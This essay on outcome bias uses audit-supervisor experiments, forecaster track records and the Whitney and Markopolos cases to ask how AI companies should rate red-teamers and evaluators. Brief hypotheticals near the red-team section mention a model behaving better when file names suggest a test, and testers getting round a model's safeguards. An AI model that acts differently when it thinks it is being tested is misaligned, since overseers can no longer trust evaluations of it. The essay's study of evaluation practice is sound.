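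Experience seems to reduce outcome bias but not eliminate it. Aiyer and colleagues cite research that found weaker outcome bias among more senior people in medicine. They also cite a study of basketball coaches, who make strategy decisions repeatedly and have a great deal to lose. The coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even one so narrow that they could learn almost nothing from it. Studies with professional auditors come closer still to an evaluator's work.

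### What reduces the biases

Asking people to ignore the result does little. In Fischhoff's experiments, it reduced the average shift only from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Explaining the bias doesn't reliably prevent it either. Salmen and colleagues described it to all their participants beforehand, and it still appeared. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people remembered their confidence before a task as closer to how well they then did than it had been (*d* = 0.36), and training in awareness of their own thinking made no significant difference. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies which tried to reduce hindsight bias did not show smaller effects overall.

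Comparing cases works better. When Kneer and Skoczeń showed 84 people both versions of the flood story side by side, the outcome's effect on blame fell from 0.70 to 0.49 and its effect on punishment from 1.18 to 0.63. Over 60% of them blamed the lucky and unlucky farmers equally, and about 80% gave the two floods prior probabilities within five points of each other. A company could similarly compare the report that made an evaluator famous with one the same evaluator wrote, using the same methods, about a model that turned out to be sound.

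Hiding the result also helps. For the story whose result they knew from the start, Salmen's participants answered first with the result on the page, then again without it and with a reminder not to use it. Their average estimate fell from 59% to 49%, about the same as for a story whose result they had not yet learned. This may be less impressive than it sounds, because each story had two possible endings and anyone unsure could have answered "50%". Two weeks later, people's estimates tended to follow their own most recent answer rather than what they knew about the result. A board might therefore do well to ask members to estimate how the risk looked beforehand without the accident report on the table, and before they have committed themselves to another figure.

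Judging the risk before learning the result helped little. Kneer and Skoczeń had people estimate the chance of a flood, then told them what happened and asked again. The outcome's effects on perceived probability and blame were slightly smaller than without the first estimate, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Having people consider other ways events could have turned out reduced the bias somewhat. The most effective of the three remedies was having an expert state how likely the harm had been, given what anyone could have known at the time.

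For AI models, such an expert may be hard to find. The evaluator's own estimate can't be the standard for judging the evaluator, and outside experts may disagree about the risk or already know about the accident. A company could record several people's estimates before each release.

The weak effect of judging first is less of a problem if nobody has to judge again. Kneer and Skoczeń asked for a second estimate after the result, but a company doesn't need one. It can have reviewers rate an evaluator's choice of tests and reasoning before the release, then use that rating when deciding whom to hire next. Some scientific journals already do something similar by accepting or rejecting a study based on its plan, before anyone has collected the data. If an accident later reveals something about the evaluator's work that the reviewers could not have seen, the company can add a note about it and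 leave the original rating in place.

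## Experiments on how auditors are rated for following up suspicions

A financial auditor checks whether a company's accounts are right. Junior staff do much of the detailed work, and sometimes one of them notices a warning sign, such as sales that keep rising while the number of customers falls. Following it up takes unplanned time and annoys the client, and there is usually an innocent explanation. The supervisor then rates the junior's work, knowing how it turned out.

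An AI red-teamer is often in the same position. They might see a model behave oddly in one test, spend three days investigating and find a bug in the testing software. Nobody appears to have studied how employers rate such work on AI. Auditing is the closest parallel available, because researchers have run experiments on auditors for at least two decades, mostly with working professionals.

Material misstatements, which are errors or frauds in the accounts big enough to matter to investors, are rare. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer's *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* cites a study of 160 sampling tests from 51 audits, in which nearly 60% of the tests found no misstatement and 90% found errors of at most 0.5% of the recorded balance. The auditors in the paper's own experiment had almost three years' experience on average, and 26% of them had never found a material misstatement. Supervisors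 can measure extra hours much more easily than good judgment, and their ratings rely heavily on whether a junior stayed within the time budget.

### The same work with two results

Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, asked audit supervisors to rate a staff member who had followed up a warning sign. The staff member's reasoning and actions were the same in every version, and only the result differed. Supervisors gave higher ratings when the follow-up uncovered a misstatement than when it didn't.

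Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer describe an adapted version of the case. A staff auditor is checking the sales of one division of a manufacturer. The financial figures fit the reported sales, but non-financial measures, such as the number of customers, do not. The auditor investigates, goes over budget and strains relations with the client's managers. The division turns out to have moved some operations overseas, and further tests show that the sales figure is correct.

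Asking the supervisor first raised juniors' ratings in the 2016 experiments, but Brazel and colleagues found that it did not effectively reduce the difference in ratings between the two results. Schaefer and Brazel, in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I*, add that the difference remained even when the supervisor had approved the extra work. Supervisors were therefore marking juniors down, relative to luckier colleagues, for a decision the supervisors had approved.

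One possible reason is that a misstatement makes the extra hours look worthwhile. Jones and Chen (2005), in *The effect of audit outcomes on evaluators' perceptions*, had professional auditors consider how an over-budget audit had benefited the firm and then rate the auditor responsible. The results partly supported a model in which supervisors treat an overrun as an acceptable cost if it brought some benefit and as a loss otherwise.

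Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in a replication also titled *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, tested whether the original effect would shrink if a note in the budget file attributed the extra hours to the junior's follow-up work. They found the effect in three separate studies, and the note did not reduce it in any of them. Supervisors also failed to reward fruitless follow-up when the client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, was likely to protect the team from the costs. Something besides the cost seems to affect the ratings, perhaps that a search which finds nothing looks less clever afterwards.

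Two of the original researchers also worked on the replication, so a replication by an unconnected team would be stronger evidence. Junior auditors seem to know about the effect, since Brazel and colleagues found that auditors in the field expected the result of a follow-up to influence their superiors.

### Reward or penalty?

Marshall, Mullis and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the Outcome Effect*, dispute Brazel and colleagues' conclusion that supervisors penalise juniors who sensibly follow up a warning sign and find nothing. In two experiments with practising auditors, they separated the effects of the decision to follow up, the result, and the budget overrun. Juniors who found a misstatement again got higher ratings than those who didn't, but Marshall and colleagues concluded that supervisors were rewarding the find rather than penalising juniors who found nothing. They also found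 no penalty for going over budget when the search found nothing.

A comparison between finding something and finding nothing can't settle this. Suppose supervisors rate juniors from −5 to +5, with the following invented averages:

| What the junior did | Finds earn a reward | Fruitless searches earn a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Followed up and found a misstatement | +3 | +3 |
| Followed up and found nothing | +1 | +1 |
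| Saw the same warning sign and let it go | +1 | +2 |

The first two rows are identical in both columns. To learn whether juniors would be better off keeping quiet, researchers need a comparison with the third group, who saw the same sign and did nothing, and where no misstatement came to light. Marshall and colleagues' claim that juniors benefit from acting on their suspicions is about this comparison.

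A second useful comparison is with juniors whose investigation is still under way when the supervisor rates them. It would show whether learning that the search found nothing lowers the rating or learning of a misstatement raises it. The heart surgery experiments lacked this group too. The two comparisons could give different answers, since a supervisor might lower a junior's rating after a fruitless search and still rate that junior above one who did nothing.

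Even under the kinder interpretation, juniors may have little encouragement to follow up suspicions. If one follow-up in 20 finds a misstatement, a junior who investigates can expect an average rating of 1.1 in the first column, against 1 for letting the matter go, which is a small gain for working late and annoying the client. In the second column, the junior would do much better by ignoring the sign, with a rating of 2 against 1.1 for investigating.

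Firms also tend to combine each junior's ratings for the year into a ranking of juniors, which they use to decide pay and promotion. If supervisors reward only those who find something, everyone else moves down the ranking, even if no one meant to punish them. In the experiment on rewards described below, auditors estimated where they would rank if they always got the rating they had received. On a scale from 1 (bottom of the class) to 10 (top), those rated "Met Expectations" put themselves at 4.9 on average, and those rated "Exceeded Expectations" put themselves at 8.65.

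It is well established that auditors are rated higher when following up a suspicion uncovers a problem than when it doesn't, but it is still unclear whether this difference is a reward for finding something or a penalty for finding nothing. Marshall and colleagues used the better comparison, but their paper was still a working paper in 2020. In August 2023, the CV of one co-author, Stefaniak, listed a retitled version as under first-round review at a journal.

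Evidence from real workplaces is similarly ambiguous. Ferguson (2025), in *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?*, compared coaches' ratings of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses. After narrow losses, ratings were sharply lower and player turnover tripled. Ferguson interprets this as overreaction to losing, but the comparison alone can't rule out that coaches were too generous to the winners. It does show that careers can depend on results that were nearly a matter of chance.

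### When rewards backfire

The obvious remedy is to reward people for sensible searches that find nothing. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tested this on 112 audit seniors from an international firm, and analysed the answers of 110. They asked each senior to imagine having investigated a suspicious change in a client's depreciation figures. The extra work had found nothing, gone over budget and caused friction. The manager had then rated the auditor either "Met Expectations" or "Exceeded Expectations". Auditors regard only the second as a reward.

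The auditors then had to check the sales of one of the client's divisions. Reported sales had grown by 9% and the other financial data agreed, but non-financial measures had fallen by 1%, 21% or 41%, depending on the version. The case warned that more testing would probably break the budget and annoy the client. These are the shares of auditors who asked for more work, and who listed the falling measures as something to discuss with their manager:

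| Fall in the non-financial measures | More work: no reward | More work: rewarded | Tell manager: no reward | Tell manager: rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35% | 45% | 31% | 44% |
| 21% | 50% | 53% | 36% | 50% |
| 41% | 70% | 44% | 79% | 53% |

Auditors became more cautious as the warning sign got worse when there was no reward, but with a reward, the severity of the sign made little difference to what they did. They had still noticed the severity, since they rated the mismatch with reported sales as larger when the fall was larger.

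Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer explain this with prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk in which people who feel they are ahead often avoid risking what they have gained. On this account, the rewarded auditors thought they had been lucky and decided not to risk their gain. Their answers to later questions fit this explanation. They expected the manager to rate their next piece of work lower than it deserved, while the unrewarded auditors expected, if anything, a slightly generous rating. The reward also did not make the rewarded auditors feel more motivated to be sceptical.

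The evidence for harm is weaker than the headline result suggests. Over all three versions, 47% of the rewarded auditors and 53% of the others asked for more work, which is no clear difference. A big gap (44% against 70%) appeared only with the most severe sign, where the groups had 18 and 20 people. If rewards had no effect, a gap of that size would still appear by chance about one time in nine. The case that rewards backfire therefore depends on a further analysis, in which auditors who thought the rating would put them higher in their class were less likely to ask for more work. That is a correlation, and people who expect to rank highly may differ in other ways.

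NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors*, an announcement from Brazel's university, summarises two further experiments that tested the explanation. One involved 36 professional auditors and 52 accounting graduate students. The professionals responded like those in the first experiment, but students who had received a reward became more likely to follow up warning signs. The students weren't surprised to be rewarded, and Brazel concludes that auditors learn on the job to distrust such praise. This is plausible, though students and professionals also differ in ways other than their experience of supervisors.

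In the last experiment, half of 71 accounting students learned that their supervisor consistently supported sensible follow-up work, even when it found nothing. Rewards led to a bigger increase in identifying and investigating warning signs among these students than among the others. None of the students had spent years under unsupportive supervisors, so the experiment shows how a firm might start new staff well, but it is less informative about how to win back the trust of experienced staff.

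In the first experiment, among auditors who received no reward, those who said their real managers would reward a sensible but fruitless search rated their motivation at 8.53 out of 10, against 6.83 for the rest. They were also more likely to ask for more work. Having been rewarded for scepticism in general had no such relationship with what auditors did. This is only a hint, but praising experienced staff for being sceptical may do little unless some of the praise comes after searches that found nothing.

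### Which supervisors give credit anyway

Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer also surveyed 127 auditors, nearly all of whom had rated subordinates, about the case of the division that had moved operations overseas. The researchers had designed the case so that the junior's scepticism was appropriate, but respondents on average considered it slightly excessive (1.05 on a scale where 0 was appropriate and 5 was far too sceptical). All of them knew that the search had found nothing, so the survey can't show whether knowing this affected their view.

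Supervisors gave the junior higher ratings if they expected their own superiors to approve. Supervisors who had often consulted their own supervisors while following up suspicions also gave higher ratings. NC State describes this as a culture of consultation, in which senior staff encourage questions. The supervisors' own natural scepticism made no detectable difference. If these relationships are causal, telling team leaders to be fair won't fix the problem while directors keep asking them why the budget was exceeded.

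Brown and Millar's *A matter of perspective* (2023) tested a simpler remedy. Some supervising auditors were asked to take the junior's point of view before rating a junior who had followed up a warning sign. According to Mitchael's *A Mile in Their Shoes*, the prompt encouraged them to think about the junior's experience and difficulties and jot down a few notes. A control group rated the work as usual.

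Supervisors who got the prompt gave higher ratings to a junior whose sensible search had found nothing. An earlier conference abstract, also titled *A Matter of Perspective*, reports that these supervisors were about equally likely to rate the junior "above expectations" whether or not the search had found a misstatement. The prompt, which made supervisors reconsider the decision as it had looked to the junior, worked better than the note in the budget file, which explained the cost.

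It would be useful to know how the prompt affects the ratings of juniors who follow up suspicions for bad reasons. If having supervisors imagine the juniors' difficulties raises those ratings just as much, the prompt makes supervisors kinder but no better at judging whether a suspicion was reasonable.

### When a bad result is evidence of a bad audit

Results should sometimes affect how auditors are judged. Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, study a different judgment, in which people decide after something has gone wrong whether the auditor was negligent. Many earlier studies had found that people think negligence more likely once they hear about a bad outcome, and had treated this as bias. Peecher and Piercey reply that people generally should think it more likely, because careless audits lead to more bad outcomes. They ask whether people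 adjust their estimates by the right amount.

Peecher and Piercey's benchmark is Bayes' rule applied to each person's own beliefs. Suppose a juror thinks that 10% of audits are negligent, and that a serious misstatement later surfaces after 30% of negligent audits and 5% of careful ones. A misstatement is then six times as likely after a negligent audit, so this juror should raise their estimate of the chance of negligence from 10% to 40% after learning of one. A juror who raises it to 60% shows outcome bias. One who raises it only to 25% has reacted too little, which they call reverse outcome bias. An ordinary experiment that compared jurors who knew the outcome with jurors who didn't would find an outcome effect in both cases, and researchers might call both biased.

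People's errors followed a pattern that Peecher and Piercey had predicted from prospect theory, in which people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. With the same likelihood ratio of 6, the correct answers would be:

| Chance of negligence before the outcome | Correct chance afterwards | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | Too harsh |
| 50% | 86% | Too lenient |

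People tended to overreact when their own beliefs implied a fairly low chance of negligence, and to underreact when those beliefs implied a fairly high chance. Peecher and Piercey found this in both realistic and abstract settings, and both before and after people learned the outcome. Unlike in the card experiment, where errors depended on the strength of the evidence, the errors here depend on how likely negligence is after the evidence is taken into account. The evidence can be equally strong in both rows.

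If people judge AI evaluators in the same way, they will be too hard on a careful evaluator who misses a fault and too easy on one they already had good reason to think careless. Training a board to pay less attention to results would help in the first case and make the second worse. A related legal essay, *Hindsight Evidence*, argues that information about how things turned out can be real evidence of a bad decision, although courts have usually worried that it can prejudice a jury. The essay also proposes a way to decide how much weight such information deserves.

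The benchmark tests only whether people's conclusions fit their own beliefs. A juror who wrongly thinks careful audits almost never miss a misstatement can follow Bayes' rule and still condemn a careful auditor.

The same arithmetic shows roughly how much the result of a follow-up should change a supervisor's opinion of a junior. Suppose a skilled junior's suspicions lead to a misstatement 10% of the time and an unskilled junior's 5% of the time, and the supervisor thinks each kind of junior equally likely. A find should raise the estimate that the junior is skilled from 50% to 67%. A fruitless search should lower it only to 49%, since most searches by skilled juniors also find nothing. A supervisor who rewarded finds and hardly penalised fruitless searches, as Marshall and colleagues report, would be close to these estimates. A large penalty for finding nothing would be hard to justify.

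The supervisors in the audit experiments could see the warning sign and the junior's reasons, so even a find should earn the junior less credit. A firm may still want to pay a bonus for a find because it is valuable, but that is separate from deciding who has good judgment.

### What ratings could teach a red team

Suppose an AI company rates its red-teamers by how many confirmed faults they report. One of them notices that a model behaves better when file names suggest a test, investigates for three days, and finds that the difference was a coincidence. A colleague spends the same three days on well-known ways of getting round a model's safeguards and reports four new examples. If the colleague gets the better rating, the first tester will learn not to investigate the next odd result, and the company will hear about more faults that are quick to demonstrate and fewer that are hard to pin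 down.

The ratings could also affect what testers report. In the rewards experiment, auditors who had been praised were less likely to tell their manager about the worst warning sign (53% versus 79%). This would be especially harmful in AI testing, because one person's unexplained observation may make sense only when combined with another person's, as happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face.

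Red-teaming differs from auditing in ways that could make these effects stronger or weaker. Companies hire red teams to find failures, so managers may be more tolerant of time spent looking for them than an audit manager with a fixed fee. A red team can also usually find some minor way to make a model misbehave, so it can report something trivial instead of nothing. Auditors have few such substitutes. On the other hand, outside evaluators who get less than a week with a model lose much of that time to one fruitless search. An auditor can often establish that the accounts are correct, while a red-teamer may have to stop without knowing whether the model has a fault, and a manager could easily treat that unresolved suspicion as a failure.

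If a company rewards every search, it will encourage testers to chase every lead. The researchers in these experiments wrote the auditors' suspicions to be reasonable, but a real company has to tell good leads from bad ones. It could ask testers to write down, before investigating, what they saw, why it might matter and what innocent explanations they have considered. A manager could then rate the lead on those reasons. Auditors' files are a poor record of good leads, because a misstatement appears in the list of corrections to the accounts, while a sensible search that finds nothing may leave no record that anyone else sees. The failed experiment with the budget file suggests that a written record won't be enough if managers still rate people by what they found.

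Ratings can also teach auditors to please clients. Johansen, in *Performance evaluations in audit firms*, found more dysfunctional behaviour among auditors where ratings focused on clients, and evidence that a focus on quality could limit it. Testers at an AI evaluator might similarly drop awkward questions before they reach a report if their ratings depend on the developer's good opinion.

Training may add to the problem. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer note that accounting firms routinely teach scepticism with cases that contain a misstatement. They suggest also using cases where a suspicion is reasonable but the accounts are correct, so that juniors get used to such investigations and supervisors get used to rewarding them. Red teams could also include some sound models in their exercises and give full marks for a well-reasoned investigation that finds nothing.

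## Forecasters' records around a famous correct call

When somebody famously predicts a disaster, the public usually knows only that the person was right, whereas an audit supervisor can read a junior's reasons for following up a suspicion. To learn whether the forecaster is often right, people would have to look up their other forecasts. Economists' forecasts are fairly easy to look up, because the Wall Street Journal has surveyed many of the same economists repeatedly.

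Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that an accurate prediction of an extreme event may be a sign of poor forecasting ability. Their evidence is a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and three years of survey data. None of it concerns AI, but the model could also describe an evaluator who predicts trouble from test results.

### Why overreaction produces famous hits

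Extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who consider all the available information seldom predict them. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who rely on intuition or overreact to signals predict them much more often. They are usually wrong, but they make so many extreme predictions that they can make most of the correct ones. Christina Fang told the New Yorker that these forecasters "tend to overestimate how likely extreme events are", according to NYU Stern's *Prof. Christina Fang's research on the prediction of extreme events is mentioned*.

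An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the number of serious incidents a new AI model causes in its first year follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, so one model in 44 causes more than 90. An evaluator's tests estimate this number for each model, with errors that also follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. The best forecast is then halfway between 50 and the test result. The careful evaluator in the table below reports this forecast, while the overreacting one has equally good tests but reports the raw result. The well-informed evaluator has much more accurate tests, with a standard deviation of 5 for the errors, and also moves the results towards 50 by the right amount.

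| Evaluator | Forecasts above 90, per 10,000 | How many of those are correct | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 23 | 14 | 14 incidents |
| Overreacting | 786 | 145 | 20 incidents |
| Well-informed | 196 | 161 | 5 incidents |

The overreacting evaluator correctly predicts ten times as many disasters as the careful one, despite being less accurate overall. If one evaluator in ten overreacts and the rest are careful, the one who overreacts will make 53% of the correct disaster predictions.

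The well-informed evaluator makes slightly more correct extreme forecasts than the overreacting one, so a company that hears only about these will struggle to tell the best evaluator from the worst. But the overreacting evaluator wrongly predicts a disaster 641 times, compared with 35 times for the well-informed one. Denrell's claim that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all is too strong if some forecasters have much better information than others, as an evaluator with access to a model's internal workings might.

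The overreacting evaluator's forecasts are still useful to a company that knows about the habit, because moving each one halfway back towards 50 gives exactly the careful evaluator's forecast. The harm comes from taking the forecasts literally, which people are most likely to do just after one has come true.

Competition can have a similar effect even if nobody misreads a signal. Liu and Tsay describe a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March in which many firms compete for first place. As the number of firms grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the firm with the most variable results, whatever its average. A newspaper runs this kind of contest when it looks for the person who came closest to predicting an accident.

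### Six correct calls and the worst record

The Wall Street Journal asked roughly 50 economists every six months to predict figures such as inflation and unemployment, according to a Boston Globe article quoted in FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011). Denrell and Fang studied the predictions from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall.

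One analyst correctly predicted six extreme outcomes, more than anyone else, but also had by far the worst overall record. According to Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, this analyst's forecasts differed from the results by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other forecasters. The six correct calls may not have been luck in the ordinary sense, because someone who often departs from the consensus will fairly regularly be right when the consensus is badly wrong.

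Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, who made the most accurate forecast in the last period of the data. Sohn was one of the few who predicted high inflation, and credited an intuition developed after visiting a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. One factory visit is a weak signal about a national economy, so Sohn's forecast looks like the overreaction in the model. But three rankings are too few to establish how good a forecaster Sohn was, and Denrell chose the example because it illustrated the finding.

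The laboratory experiments gave similar results. Denrell reports that people whose wild predictions came true were the worst predictors on average. According to Warwick Business School, where Denrell worked, the wild predictions came from people who were more tolerant of risk and more willing to be nonconformists. The experiments are useful because participants could not gain fame from a bold guess.

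Denrell also says that people remember these forecasters' hits and turn to them for advice. The survey data can't support that claim because they cover only economists' predictions, not whom readers trusted. They do show that trusting economists because of their correct extreme calls would have been a mistake in those three years.

### Objections to the study

A contributor to the website Daily Speculations, who had worked on forecasting studies with the economist Victor Zarnowitz, complained that Denrell and Fang used only three years of old data and an accuracy measure the contributor had never seen. The short period is a weakness, because surveys every six months from July 2002 to July 2005 give only seven rounds, all under similar economic conditions. A forecaster's predictions for different figures in a round also aren't independent, since someone who expects a boom will probably predict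 both high inflation and high interest rates.

The 20% threshold also meant that an "extreme" outcome could be close to the average prediction. If the average prediction for inflation was 2%, an outcome of 2.4% qualified. When short-term interest rates were around 1%, as in 2003, a difference of 0.2 percentage points was enough. Few of these calls can have resembled predicting a financial crisis. Percentage errors also look large when the underlying numbers are small, which may partly explain the 41.5%.

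The same critic reports a correlation of 0.53 between economists' success at predicting extreme outcomes and their average error, and says it arises partly from how the measure works. Someone whose forecasts are often far from the consensus will make more correct extreme calls, and also large errors whenever the consensus is about right. With so few economists, the analyst with six correct calls could alone account for much of the correlation.

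But the correlation didn't have to be positive. Economists who departed from the consensus only when it was about to be wrong would have had both more correct extreme calls and smaller errors, like the well-informed evaluator in the table. The critic's account of how the finding comes about is largely Denrell and Fang's own explanation.

A much larger data set supports part of their argument. Deaves, Lei and Schröder, in *Forecaster Overconfidence and Market Survey Performance*, analysed over 20,000 forecasts of the German stock market index from a monthly survey between February 2003 and May 2010. They point out that share prices vary so much that someone with perfect foresight would make extremely variable forecasts, but the forecasters whose predictions varied more had larger errors. This was also true among people who had made at least 30 forecasts, and the results were broadly similar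 without the crisis years of 2007 and 2008.

Deaves and colleagues then tested whether ignoring the boldest forecasters would help. After the survey's first year, the average forecast had a squared error only about 1% lower than that of always predicting the historical average return. Dropping the 70% of forecasters whose predictions had varied most over the previous 12 months raised that improvement to 4.4%. This method uses only a record of each person's predictions, so it can be applied without judging who was right.

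Share prices are close to unpredictable, so bold forecasts of them are mostly noise. Denrell contrasts trading, where results vary for many reasons, with the 100 metres, which an unskilled runner never wins. The economists' records are therefore most relevant to evaluators who predict events such as next year's accidents, and least relevant to red teams that can make a model fail on demand.

It is also unclear why some economists are bolder. Denrell and Fang chose the Journal's survey partly because they thought its forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic. Studying the same panel's interest and exchange rate predictions, Mitchell and Pearce found evidence consistent with independent forecasters making more radical predictions than those at financial institutions. An independent consultant probably gains more from publicity than a bank's economist does. Asking a bold evaluator in private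 might get a company more sensible forecasts if incentives cause the boldness, but it won't help if the cause is poor judgment.

### After the hit

The economist Nouriel Roubini became famous for warning in 2006 that a housing collapse would lead to a wider financial crisis. In January 2009 he predicted that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, but it ended the year at almost $80. In March he predicted that the S&P 500 would fall below 600 that year, but it finished above 1,115. Econlib suggests that his strategy was to differ from the consensus, which would make him sometimes spectacularly right and sometimes spectacularly wrong.

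FT Alphaville defends the 2006 warning on different grounds, saying that its arguments were strong and would have been useful even if the recession had been milder. That is a good reason to respect the warning, but it gives little reason to trust the same forecaster on other subjects. An explanation of how mortgage losses spread to banks, for example, contains little about the price of oil. FT Alphaville also mentions a "40 Per Cent Rule", which Roubini used when discussing the chance of a second recession. Unless somebody records and scores their forecasts, forecasters who give events a 40% chance can keep taking credit when one happens and pointing to the other 60% when it doesn't.

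A correct prediction may also make a forecaster worse. According to the Boston Globe article, published in extracts as *Inside the Paradox of Predictions* (2011), it can lead to overconfidence, then bolder bets and more errors. If so, even an evaluator whose first catch showed real skill needs continued scrutiny, especially once journalists start asking for opinions on many subjects. The article also describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of more than 80,000 political predictions, in which the experts most in demand were bolder and less accurate. Experts in the study who foresaw the break-up of Yugoslavia also expected civil wars in Hungary and Romania, which did not happen.

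### Meredith Whitney: from a bank to city finances

In October 2007 Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst at CIBC World Markets, wrote that Citigroup was so short of capital that it would have to cut its dividend or sell assets. Citigroup's chief executive resigned within days, and the bank cut its dividend in January. Whitney became one of the best-known analysts on Wall Street and started her own firm.

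In December 2010 she predicted on the American television programme *60 Minutes* that there would be 50 to 100 sizable defaults by US cities, counties and other local borrowers, perhaps more, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. When the interviewer asked when people should start worrying, she said within the next 12 months. Many people took this as the deadline for the defaults, though she hadn't quite said so.

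Investors withdrew roughly $14 billion from municipal bond funds. Whitney wasn't responsible for all of it, because withdrawals had begun in November, before the interview. The wave of defaults never came. Jefferson County, Alabama, went bankrupt in November 2011 and Detroit in July 2013. Both bankruptcies were very large, but two is far short of 50 sizable defaults. Municipal bonds returned over 10% in 2011, so investors who sold because of the forecast missed that return.

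Some of Whitney's expertise did apply to state and city finances. She knew how to read accounts and notice an institution paying out more than it could afford, and her team had spent two years on the finances of the 15 largest states. Many places did have serious budget problems. Her mistake was to expect those problems to lead to defaults. She had predicted that Citigroup would cut its dividend, which banks often do when they are short of capital. But a city that is short of money can raise taxes, cut services or put off pension contributions, and it will usually try all of these before it stops paying bondholders. The rating agency Moody's had counted only 54 defaults among the municipal borrowers it rated between 1970 and 2009. Whitney predicted about that many or more in a short time, and being right about Citigroup was little evidence that she knew how cities behave under pressure.

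Her fame transferred completely. A municipal bond specialist with the same forecast and no Citigroup call would probably not have been on national television.

Whitney had defenders, including Fortune magazine. Henry Blodget, a former Wall Street analyst quoted by FT Alphaville, argued soon after the broadcast that whether or not she was right, the whole country now knew about the shortfalls and dozens of analysts were gathering data on them. That attention was a real benefit, but it is a poor test of a forecaster because any sufficiently alarming forecast from a famous person would attract it. The analysts could have studied city budgets without a prediction of 50 to 100 defaults, and investors would then have had less reason to sell at a bad time.

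An AI evaluator could easily make the same mistake. Someone who correctly reports that a company's monitoring is poor might go on to predict that its models will cause a disaster within a year. Besides monitoring, that prediction depends on what the models would try to do, how quickly the company would respond and what other safeguards exist, and the evaluator may know very little about those.

### Harry Markopolos: from Madoff to General Electric

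Harry Markopolos worked at an investment firm in Boston, where he dealt with options, which are contracts to buy or sell assets at an agreed price. Around 2000 his employer wanted to know how the New York fund manager Bernard Madoff earned such steady profits. Markopolos concluded that Madoff couldn't be earning them honestly. The returns were far too smooth for the strategy Madoff described, and a fund that size would have needed more options than existed in the market to carry it out.

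He took his suspicions to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, in 2000 and several more times over the next eight years. In a long 2005 memo, he listed about 30 warning signs and said it was highly likely that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money. The SEC didn't uncover the fraud. Madoff confessed in December 2008, when investors tried to withdraw more money than the fund had. The SEC's inspector general later found that the agency had received enough detailed complaints to justify a thorough investigation but had never carried out a competent one.

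This warning was much better than most famous ones. It named the person and the type of fraud, and the SEC could have checked the main argument by asking who had sold Madoff the options. By the earlier test of whether a bad evaluator could have said the same thing, Markopolos earned a great deal of trust on similar questions.

On 15 August 2019 Harry Markopolos published a report calling General Electric (GE) "a bigger fraud than Enron", the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and put the fraud at $38 billion. Much of the report argued that GE had set aside far too little money for future claims on long-term care insurance, which covers services such as nursing homes. GE's shares fell by about 11% that day. The company denied the accusations, its chief executive bought nearly $2 million of shares, and the price recovered most of the loss the next day.

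Markopolos disclosed a financial interest in the report. He had shown it in advance to a hedge fund that was betting on a fall in GE's shares, and the fund had agreed to pay him part of its profits. Such a bet makes money if other investors believe the report for a day or two, whether or not it is true. His reputation from the Madoff case was therefore worth money, as it had not been when he was writing to the SEC. His financial interest doesn't make the report wrong, but the fall in the share price isn't evidence that he was right.

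In December 2020 GE paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about its power and insurance businesses, without admitting or denying them. Markopolos had been right that GE's insurance disclosures deserved suspicion. But GE had revealed the SEC's inquiry, and a plan to add about $15 billion to its insurance reserves, in January 2018, well before his report. The settlement covered misleading statements from 2015 to 2017 and did not support the $38 billion figure or the comparison with Enron. GE survived. It sold businesses, paid down debt and had split into three separate public companies by April 2024.

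Markopolos's skill at finding figures that don't fit together was useful in examining GE, but the evidence couldn't justify the certainty he had about Madoff, whose claimed trades would have required more options than existed. The right reserve for long-term care depends on how long people will live and what nursing will cost decades from now, and honest experts can disagree about it by billions of dollars. A gap between GE's reserves and an outsider's estimate could mean fraud, optimism or an error in the estimate. Investors who remembered how the SEC had ignored Markopolos may have given too little thought to optimism or error.

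An AI company should therefore ask which part of an evaluator's earlier reasoning the new warning reuses. Suppose a red-teamer became known for finding that a model leaked private data, and now warns that another company's model could help make a biological weapon. If the red-teamer used the same method to get around the safeguards, the earlier success is relevant to that part of the warning. But a biologist would need to judge whether the model's answers would help someone make a weapon.

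### The second calls that nobody remembers

Whitney and Markopolos are well known for their second calls as well as their first, so they are a poor sample of people with one famous success. An analyst who follows a famous call with ten years of sound, quiet work, or who tries a new field and attracts no attention, seldom becomes a case study. The two cases show that an analyst's reputation can move markets in a field where the analyst is less expert, but not how often this happens or whether such people's second calls are usually worse than other analysts'.

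After the Madoff case, Markopolos worked with whistleblowers who accused large banks of overcharging pension funds for currency exchange. BNY Mellon agreed to pay $714 million in 2015 and State Street $530 million in 2016 to settle claims about such charges. Readers who compare only Madoff with GE will miss this less famous work and underestimate how well his judgment carried over to other cases.

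No published data set seems to track how many forecasters made further good calls after a first bold success. Denrell thinks that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be luck than a sign of skill, and the analyst with six correct calls shows the risk of counting only hits. Forecasting skill can last. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) reports that about 70% of the "superforecasters" in one project kept that status the next year, but they had earned it by being accurate over many questions rather than by making one famous call.

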